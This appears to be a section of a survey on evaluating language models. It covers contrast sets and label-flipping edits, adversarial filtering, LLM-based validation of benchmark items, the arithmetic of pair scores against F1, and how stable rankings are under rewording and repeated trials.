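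| Implied criticism | Our school switched from casual clothes to uniforms. It cost parents a lot of money, but it made the headteacher happy. | Against |
| Label unchanged | Our school switched from casual clothes to uniforms. Although it cost parents a lot of money, it made the pupils happy. | For |

In the version with a new referent, the sentence containing "it" is unchanged, but "it" now refers to the switch away from uniforms. If a model got the original right and still answers "for", the model may have linked the happy pupils to the word "uniforms" without working out what "it" refers to, or it may have resolved "it" correctly but misread the direction of the switch. Asking the model what the pupils wear now would help separate these explanations.

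If the model answers "for" when "although" replaces "but", it may treat the two words alike or give most weight to the last clause. This error would not support Pietroń and colleagues' claim about the first clause, because a model that relied on that clause would get this version right. The error might not be a failure of reading, because some people would say that happy pupils matter more than money whichever word joins the clauses. If annotators disagree about the label, the researcher should drop the item.

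In the headteacher version, a benefit still follows "but", though most readers would hear a complaint that parents paid and only the head gained. The answer "for" probably reflects a literal reading, although the model may have detected the possible irony and classified the speaker as sincere. "No argument" could again result from a strict definition of an argument.

The last version checks whether the model changes its answer when it shouldn't. If the model answers "against" both here and on the earlier version with "although", it may be reacting to the word rather than to the clause that follows. Its correct answer on the earlier version would then be no evidence that it understands concessions.

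*DeltaLogic* (2026) measures two kinds of mistake on edited logic problems. "Inertia" is how often a model keeps its old answer when the correct label changes, and "over-flip" is how often it changes its answer when the label stays the same. Without items whose label stays the same, a model that changed its answer after every edit would look perfect.

A real test would need many such sets on different topics. Half of them should start from an argument against the thesis, because in this set a program that always answered "against" would get all three label-changing edits right.

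### Edits that change more than intended

Editors can introduce new shortcuts while removing old ones. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised film reviews from original ones, and it was correct 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The revised reviews were also easier to classify by their words. A linear classifier trained and tested on revised reviews scored 91%, compared with 80% for one trained and tested on the same number of originals. To make a review positive, workers often inserted words such as "great" and "best", so a model could label many of these reviews without using any link between clauses.

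*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) also points out that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that may matter to a text's label. Two workers who revised the same review did tend to change different words, with an average overlap of about a quarter.

Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that the traces left by revision depend on the task. In the inference data, BERT told revised pairs from original ones with 64.8% to 69.7% accuracy, close to the 66.7% that always answering "revised" would have given.

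A researcher can check for such traces by running a simple word-based program on the edited set. Yadav and Bhardwaj designed their set so that the rule "a slur means misogyny" is right for exactly half of the sentences that contain a slur. In the uniform example, the referent edit passes this check because it only swaps words already in the text. To pass, the headteacher edit would need other sets in which the headteacher appears in sincere praise.

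### Items chosen against one model

Suppose two models each label 80% of 1,000 sentences correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher builds a new test from only the 200 sentences that one model got wrong, that model scores 0% on it and the other still scores 80%, even though the two were equally accurate on the full set.

Phang and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect when they filtered four datasets against each of 18 models. They trained the tested models separately from the adversaries, but nearly every model still fell several places in the ranking when the adversary came from the same pretrained model. On the inference test MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering against the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score 33%. The models' scores were then so close that a few items could change their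 order.

Filtering also left more items on which annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives examples of ambiguous and mislabelled questions from a medical test, where twelve models all missed the same 107 questions. Of the three it prints, one refers to a missing figure, and in another the option marked correct is garbled. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so the share that is faulty is unknown.

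*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks still drop questions that enough models in a panel answer correctly, and calls it circular to score models on items chosen using those models' outputs.

One argument for adversarial selection is that a test every model passes can't measure further progress, and Phang and colleagues still consider the approach workable. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score to judge how hard the set is. *Humanity's First Exam* nearly follows this advice. It used a panel of models from three companies, and 16 of the 18 models it tested came out after the items were finished. However, many of these later models are successors of the panel models and may share some of their weaknesses.

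That benchmark also shows how much checking such items need. Four people answered each starting question, and the researchers removed 64 of the 315 groups of related questions because fewer than three people answered it correctly. An audit then removed another 115 of the remaining 251 groups for problems such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers and unfaithful variants. If the researchers had relied on the models' failures alone, much of the test would have measured flaws in the test items.

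### Small sets and leaked sets

Expert-written sets are often too small to compare kinds of edit. In Gardner's set on the order of events, the model got 66.5% of the items right when the edit changed the order in which the text mentions the events, and 60.0% when it changed a connective, such as "once" to "before". Only about 96 items had a connective edit, and the difference is roughly one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the model has more trouble with connectives. *Dynabench* (2021) makes the same criticism of challenge sets in general.

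A small test set can still reveal a large failure. For example, Gardner and colleagues tested a model on sentence structure with 150 pairs, and it got only 17.3% of them entirely right. Researchers need more items to detect smaller differences. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to write sets of 3,000 items each, but the quality of those items depends on how well the model can draw the distinction they are meant to test.

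Published sets can also end up in training data. If a model has memorised both the original and its edit, it can pass without reasoning. If it has memorised only the original, it may repeat the old label after the edit, which could be mistaken for a failure to understand the new text. *Humanity's First Exam* keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private to limit leakage. With a published set, researchers can write fresh edits of the same kinds and compare the scores. A much lower score on the fresh edits would suggest memorisation, provided people find them no harder than the published ones.

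### When a language model checks the items

Checking by people is slow, so researchers may want to use a language model instead. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested this substitution in November 2026 on pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be grammatical and the other not. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked the same pairs, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately.

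Tang and Qu call a label unsupported if half or fewer of the judges chose the intended sentence. In the table, they compare each checker with the remaining judges on the English pairs.

| Checker | Agreement with the majority | Unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Language models, choosing | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Language models, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

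The models that chose between sentences agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but they missed most of the unsupported labels. A model that nearly always accepts the intended label will look accurate when most labels are right. The detection figures are rough because only 19 English labels were unsupported.

Tang and Qu then used Gemini's ratings to filter both sets and tested ten open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Even among pairs whose labels people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all flagged pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In the French set, people supported the labels of 341 of the 426 pairs that Gemini flagged.

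Part of this effect is ordinary difficulty, since the models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a single person. Removing bad labels should raise scores too, so filtering by people is the better comparison. On the French set, the models scored 3.4 points higher after filtering by Gemini than after filtering by people. On the English set and a later Dutch one, the two filters gave almost the same average. The ranking of the models barely changed either. The study is therefore good evidence that model-based checks remove valid, difficult items, but the resulting increase in scores varied and was sometimes close to zero.

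Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models prefer the same sentences because both learned from similar text, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not test discourse or the largest models. The uniform example shows how the same risk could arise in discourse. A checker that takes the remark about the headteacher literally would reject the label "against", and so remove an item that could detect models making the same mistake.

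Tang and Qu recommend using several judges, releasing each judge's answers, and sending flagged items to people for review instead of deleting the items. For the uniform set, at least three people who did not write the items could label each version without seeing its intended label or the other versions. The researcher would keep the versions the labellers agreed on and have another group answer those as a human baseline.

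## What do scores over pairs and repeated trials show?

When researchers edit a test item so that its correct label changes, they can score the original and the edit together. The pair score is the share of pairs in which a model gets both right, and it cannot exceed accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy would have a pair score of about 81% if its errors on the two items were unrelated, so a drop of that size is not evidence of a further weakness.

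### What accuracy implies about pairs

Suppose every pair contains one item whose correct label is "error" and one whose correct label is "no error". A model can treat a pair in four ways. Let p be the share of pairs it gets entirely right, e the share where it answers "error" twice, n the share where it answers "no error" twice, and w the share it gets entirely wrong. The four shares add up to 1. Sensitivity (s) is p + e and specificity (t) is p + n. Adding these two gives 2p + e + n, which equals 1 + p − w, so:

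p = s + t − 1 + w

Half of the items carry each label, so accuracy (a) is the mean of s and t, and the formula becomes:

p = 2a − 1 + w

Since w can't be negative, the pair score is at least 2a − 1. It also can't exceed s or t, because every fully correct pair contains one correct answer of each kind. Together, these limits are:

2a − 1 ≤ p ≤ min(s, t)

If errors on the two members are independent, the pair score is s × t. The table assumes that s and t are equal.

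| Accuracy on the pairs | Lowest pair score | If errors are independent | Highest pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 70% | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |

A model with 90% accuracy must have a pair score between 80% and 90%. RoBERTa's pair score on the Winograd twins was the lowest possible for its accuracy.

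The formula implies that if two models have the same accuracy, the one with the higher pair score also gets more pairs entirely wrong. With 20 errors in 100 pairs, the pair score is 80% if the errors fall in 20 different pairs and 90% if both answers are wrong in ten pairs. A model that overlooks the edit gives both members of a pair the same answer, so it makes exactly one error per pair and gets the lowest pair score possible for its accuracy. But at high accuracy, independent errors lead to nearly the same score, so a pair score close to that minimum is weak evidence that the model overlooked the edits.

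These limits depend on accuracy over both members of the pairs. An ordinary test set contains only the originals, and accuracy on it does not predict how a model will do on the edits, as BERT's failure on Niven and Kao's negated claims showed. Most of what a pair test adds therefore comes from testing the edited items, and plain accuracy over all the items is then enough to reveal a large failure.

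### How F1 and the pair score come apart

On a balanced set, F1 for the class "error" is 2s / (2 + s − t). The first three models in the table all have 60% accuracy but differ in how often they answer "error".

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Possible pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely answers "error" | 30% | 90% | 42.9% | 20–30% |
| No preference | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 20–60% |
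| Often answers "error" | 90% | 30% | 69.2% | 20–30% |
| Always answers "error" | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |

The third and last models both have a higher F1 than the second, although the third model's pair score can't exceed 30% and the last model gets no pair right. This conflict nearly disappears at high accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of the items, its F1 lies between 88.9% and 90.9%, whichever answer it gives more often.

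### Fifteen models on clinical notes

Zhang and Beheshti tested models on a task where accuracy was low. The models saw one clinical note at a time and had to decide whether it contained an error. The notes came in pairs, each made up of a correct note and a copy with an error in one sentence, such as the wrong bacterium named as the cause of an infection. Three of the four test sets had between 100 and 190 pairs, and the fourth had 286. Two of the sets were in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese.

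The 15 models were open-weight, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and five of them were specialised in medicine. Each model ran with two prompts and two sampling methods. Averaged over the test sets, 13 of the 15 had a pair score below 25%, the score expected from flipping a coin for every note. The next table shows some of the averages. Its last column follows from the formula above and is approximate because some notes had no partner or belonged to several pairs.

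| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% | 5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 83.5% | 27.8% | 17.0% | 6% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 3% |
| Flipping a coin | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25% |

Comparing the models with a coin flip makes most of them look worse than they are. Llama 3.1-70B got fewer pairs right than a coin flip would, but it also got far fewer entirely wrong. When its two answers differed, both were correct about four times out of five, compared with half the time for a coin flip. Its main problem was giving the same answer to both notes in about three quarters of the pairs. Gemma 3-4B could hardly tell the notes apart.

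High F1 scores often hid poor performance on pairs. Of the 60 combinations of model and test set, 32 had an F1 of at least 0.6 but a pair score under 25%. On three of the four test sets, none of the top three models by F1 was among the top three by pair score. Models that answered "error" more often tended to have higher F1 scores (a correlation of 0.85) and lower pair scores (−0.49).

On the largest set, MEDEC, the three models with the best F1 had the three worst pair scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%. A program that always answered "error" would have an F1 of 68.5% on this set, and none of the 15 models had a higher average F1. Zhang and Beheshti also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which got 42.3% of the pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Yet its F1 was 66%, lower than that of the program that always answered "error".

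But most of this comes from F1 rather than from single-item scoring in general. Zhang and Beheshti also report balanced accuracy, which ranged from 45% to 71% and already showed that the models were weak. If we rank the models on each test set, ten of the twelve top-three places go to the same models under balanced accuracy as under the pair score, compared with only two under F1.

The pair score also depends on the prompt. One prompt was neutral, and the other told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. Across the four settings, Llama 3.1-70B's pair score on the English part of MedErrBench ranged from 9.0% to 45.2%, while its F1 stayed between 69% and 72%. The 9.0% score therefore reflects the model answering "error" almost every time with that prompt, rather than an inability to tell the notes apart.

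Small differences between pair scores also mean little. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a rate of 50% on 200 pairs, and two of the clinical sets have only about 100 pairs.

### The right sentence and the wrong verdict

The prompts told the models to quote the words that contained the error. Zhang and Beheshti examined these quotations in pairs where a model flagged both notes. On MEDEC, the models quoted the faulty sentence in an average of 70% of these pairs, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38%, they also quoted the corresponding sentence in the correct note. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that models can find the relevant passage but can't judge whether it is correct.

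Choosing a sentence at random is a weak baseline, because the prompt defined errors as false statements about matters such as diagnosis or treatment, and a note may have only a few sentences on these. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that a model could simply quote the most prominent diagnosis. A better baseline is how often the model quotes the correct version of the same sentence. In the pairs where Qwen 3-8B flagged both notes, it quoted the faulty sentence 79% of the time and the correct version 42% of the time. So it did react to the error, even though it gave both notes the same verdict.

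None of this measures discourse-level reasoning directly. A model can follow every link between the sentences in a note and still miss that it names the wrong bacterium, because it lacks the medical knowledge. *Lost with a Map* (2026) comes closer, with pairs of dialogues that differ in which piece of information is currently valid, for example because of a correction. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the valid value in 43.4% of the dialogues but got both right in only 2.7% of the pairs, so it must often have chosen the same value in both. Llama 70B got both right in 72.1% of the pairs, and in 83.0% of a separate group that involved corrections. The failure is therefore far less common in a larger model, even though that model is well behind the best current ones.

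### Irrelevant text that changes the answers

Researchers can also make a change that shouldn't affect the answer and count how many answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They asked eight models each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without it.

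Average accuracy usually changed little. It moved by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4 on any benchmark. Some changes were larger, such as an 8.5-point gain for a small Gemini model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Accuracy on individual questions changed much more. The researchers averaged the size of the change on each question, ignoring its direction. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 78.0% with and without the made-up words, but the average change per question was 4.3 points. Losses on some questions lowered overall accuracy by about 2.2 points, and gains on others raised it by the same amount. On the tenth of questions with the largest losses, accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

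Some change would appear even if the added text had no effect, because a model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. The researchers estimated this chance change by repeatedly comparing random samples of the answers given without added text, then subtracted it from the measured change. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, it was 2.2 of the original 6.5 points. Chance adds little to a change that is already large, so subtracting the full amount probably understates the effect, if anything.

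This is good evidence that a stable average can hide unstable answers, but not that there is a hidden slice, a kind of question that models in general get wrong. The changes were reproducible within each model, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the trials on MMLU-Pro, but the average correlation between different models was 0.00. Questions that other models judged ambiguous were no more affected than the rest.

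Most of the errors that the added text introduced also had little to do with reading. A language model classified GPT-5.4's mistakes on the MMLU-Pro questions with the largest changes. Of the new errors, 61.6% were calculation errors, and only 6.3% came from answering a different question from the one asked.

The models ran with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off. When GPT-4.1 had to work step by step, its average change on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Users who let a model reason first would see a smaller effect, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not disappear.

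Translation can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models answered 433 questions in two languages, and overall accuracy did not differ between the languages. Yet each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages. Each model answered each question only once per language, so we can't tell how many of these differences would also have appeared if it had answered twice in the same language.

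### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* combines repeated trials with edited questions. Its prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that require the same skill. Each model answered every prompt six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five leading models were nearly always right on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

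Over 16 tries, even rare errors add up. If errors were independent, the chance of 16 right answers would be a<sup>16</sup>.

| Model | Single try | 16 tries, if errors were independent | 16 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |

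All five models were far more consistent than their single-try accuracy would imply if errors were independent, because their errors recur on the same prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.5% chance of being right four times in a row, so it got nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong.

Errors on different prompts in the same family, however, were almost independent. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four prompts. A model that lacked the skill a family tests should fail on several of its prompts. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other prompts together accounted for only 11 wrong tries. That variant may be harder, or it may have a flaw that the checks missed.

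Strict scores also magnify faults unrelated to a model's ability. A safety filter blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Wrong reference labels have the same effect. If 1% of the labels are wrong and each falls in a different family, a perfect model loses one point of accuracy but four points on the strict score.

The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure on the 57 text-only families, but few of these families test discourse-level reasoning.

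### Do stricter scores change the ranking?

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a stricter score lowered every model's result but reversed the order of only two neighbouring pairs among 18 models. The ordinary score is therefore still a good guide to which model is better. The strict score spread the models further apart, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points instead of 6.6, but its margins of error were also larger.

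In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five rewordings of each question. Most models did worse on the reworded questions. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. But the models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. At 0.9, two rankings agree on the order of 95% of pairs of models.

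That agreement is partly due to the choice of models, whose average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%. Almost any test would rank a model at 87% above one at 24%, but the order of models with similar accuracy is more likely to change from test to test.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared 23 models on three benchmarks after replacing words with synonyms or rearranging sentences. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average but barely changed the models' ranking (Kendall's tau was 0.98). Some of that drop probably comes from damaged questions. In one, the correct answer "hierarchy of needs", the name of a well-known theory, became "ladder of necessities". On the other two benchmarks, about reading comprehension and clinical guidelines, tau was between 0.87 and 0.93. Even a tau of 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs of models kept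 their order, though Kostić and colleagues call such rankings brittle.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which compared six open-weight models, provides stronger evidence against stable rankings. When the researchers padded the prompts with quotation marks and new lines, the rank correlation with the original order fell to between 0.63 and 0.67. These were the most disruptive changes in the study, and with only six models, a few reversals can lower the correlation a lot.

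| Comparison | Models | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam*: one try and 16 tries | 18 | tau 0.97 |
| Lunardi and colleagues: original and reworded questions | 34 | tau above 0.9 |
| Kostić and colleagues: original and reworded questions | 23 | tau 0.87–0.99 |
| *Brittlebench*: original and padded prompts, worst cases | 6 | rank correlation 0.63–0.67 |
| Zhang and Beheshti: balanced accuracy and pair score | 15 | rank correlation 0.90 |
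| Zhang and Beheshti: F1 and pair score | 15 | rank correlation −0.55 |

The last two rows use rankings calculated from the models' average sensitivity and specificity. They suggest that the choice between F1 and balanced accuracy can matter much more than the choice between single items and pairs.

Consistency differs from accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with over 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). They could not fully explain the negative correlation. One likely reason is that six of the smaller models had almost exactly the same scores on every benchmark, all near 25%. This would happen if each of them always chose the same option, which would also make them perfectly consistent.

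*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case on clinical questions, where Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but the least accurate. In *SCORE* (2025), which included much larger models, accuracy and consistency generally rose together. Consistency scores are therefore useful only alongside accuracy scores.

The agreement between rankings may not carry over to contrast sets. Rewording a question doesn't change its correct answer, so a model that relies on a shortcut can often keep using it and keep its rank. A single edit that reverses the correct label can distinguish a model that relies on words such as "asthma" from an equally accurate one that follows the argument, even if rewording never does.
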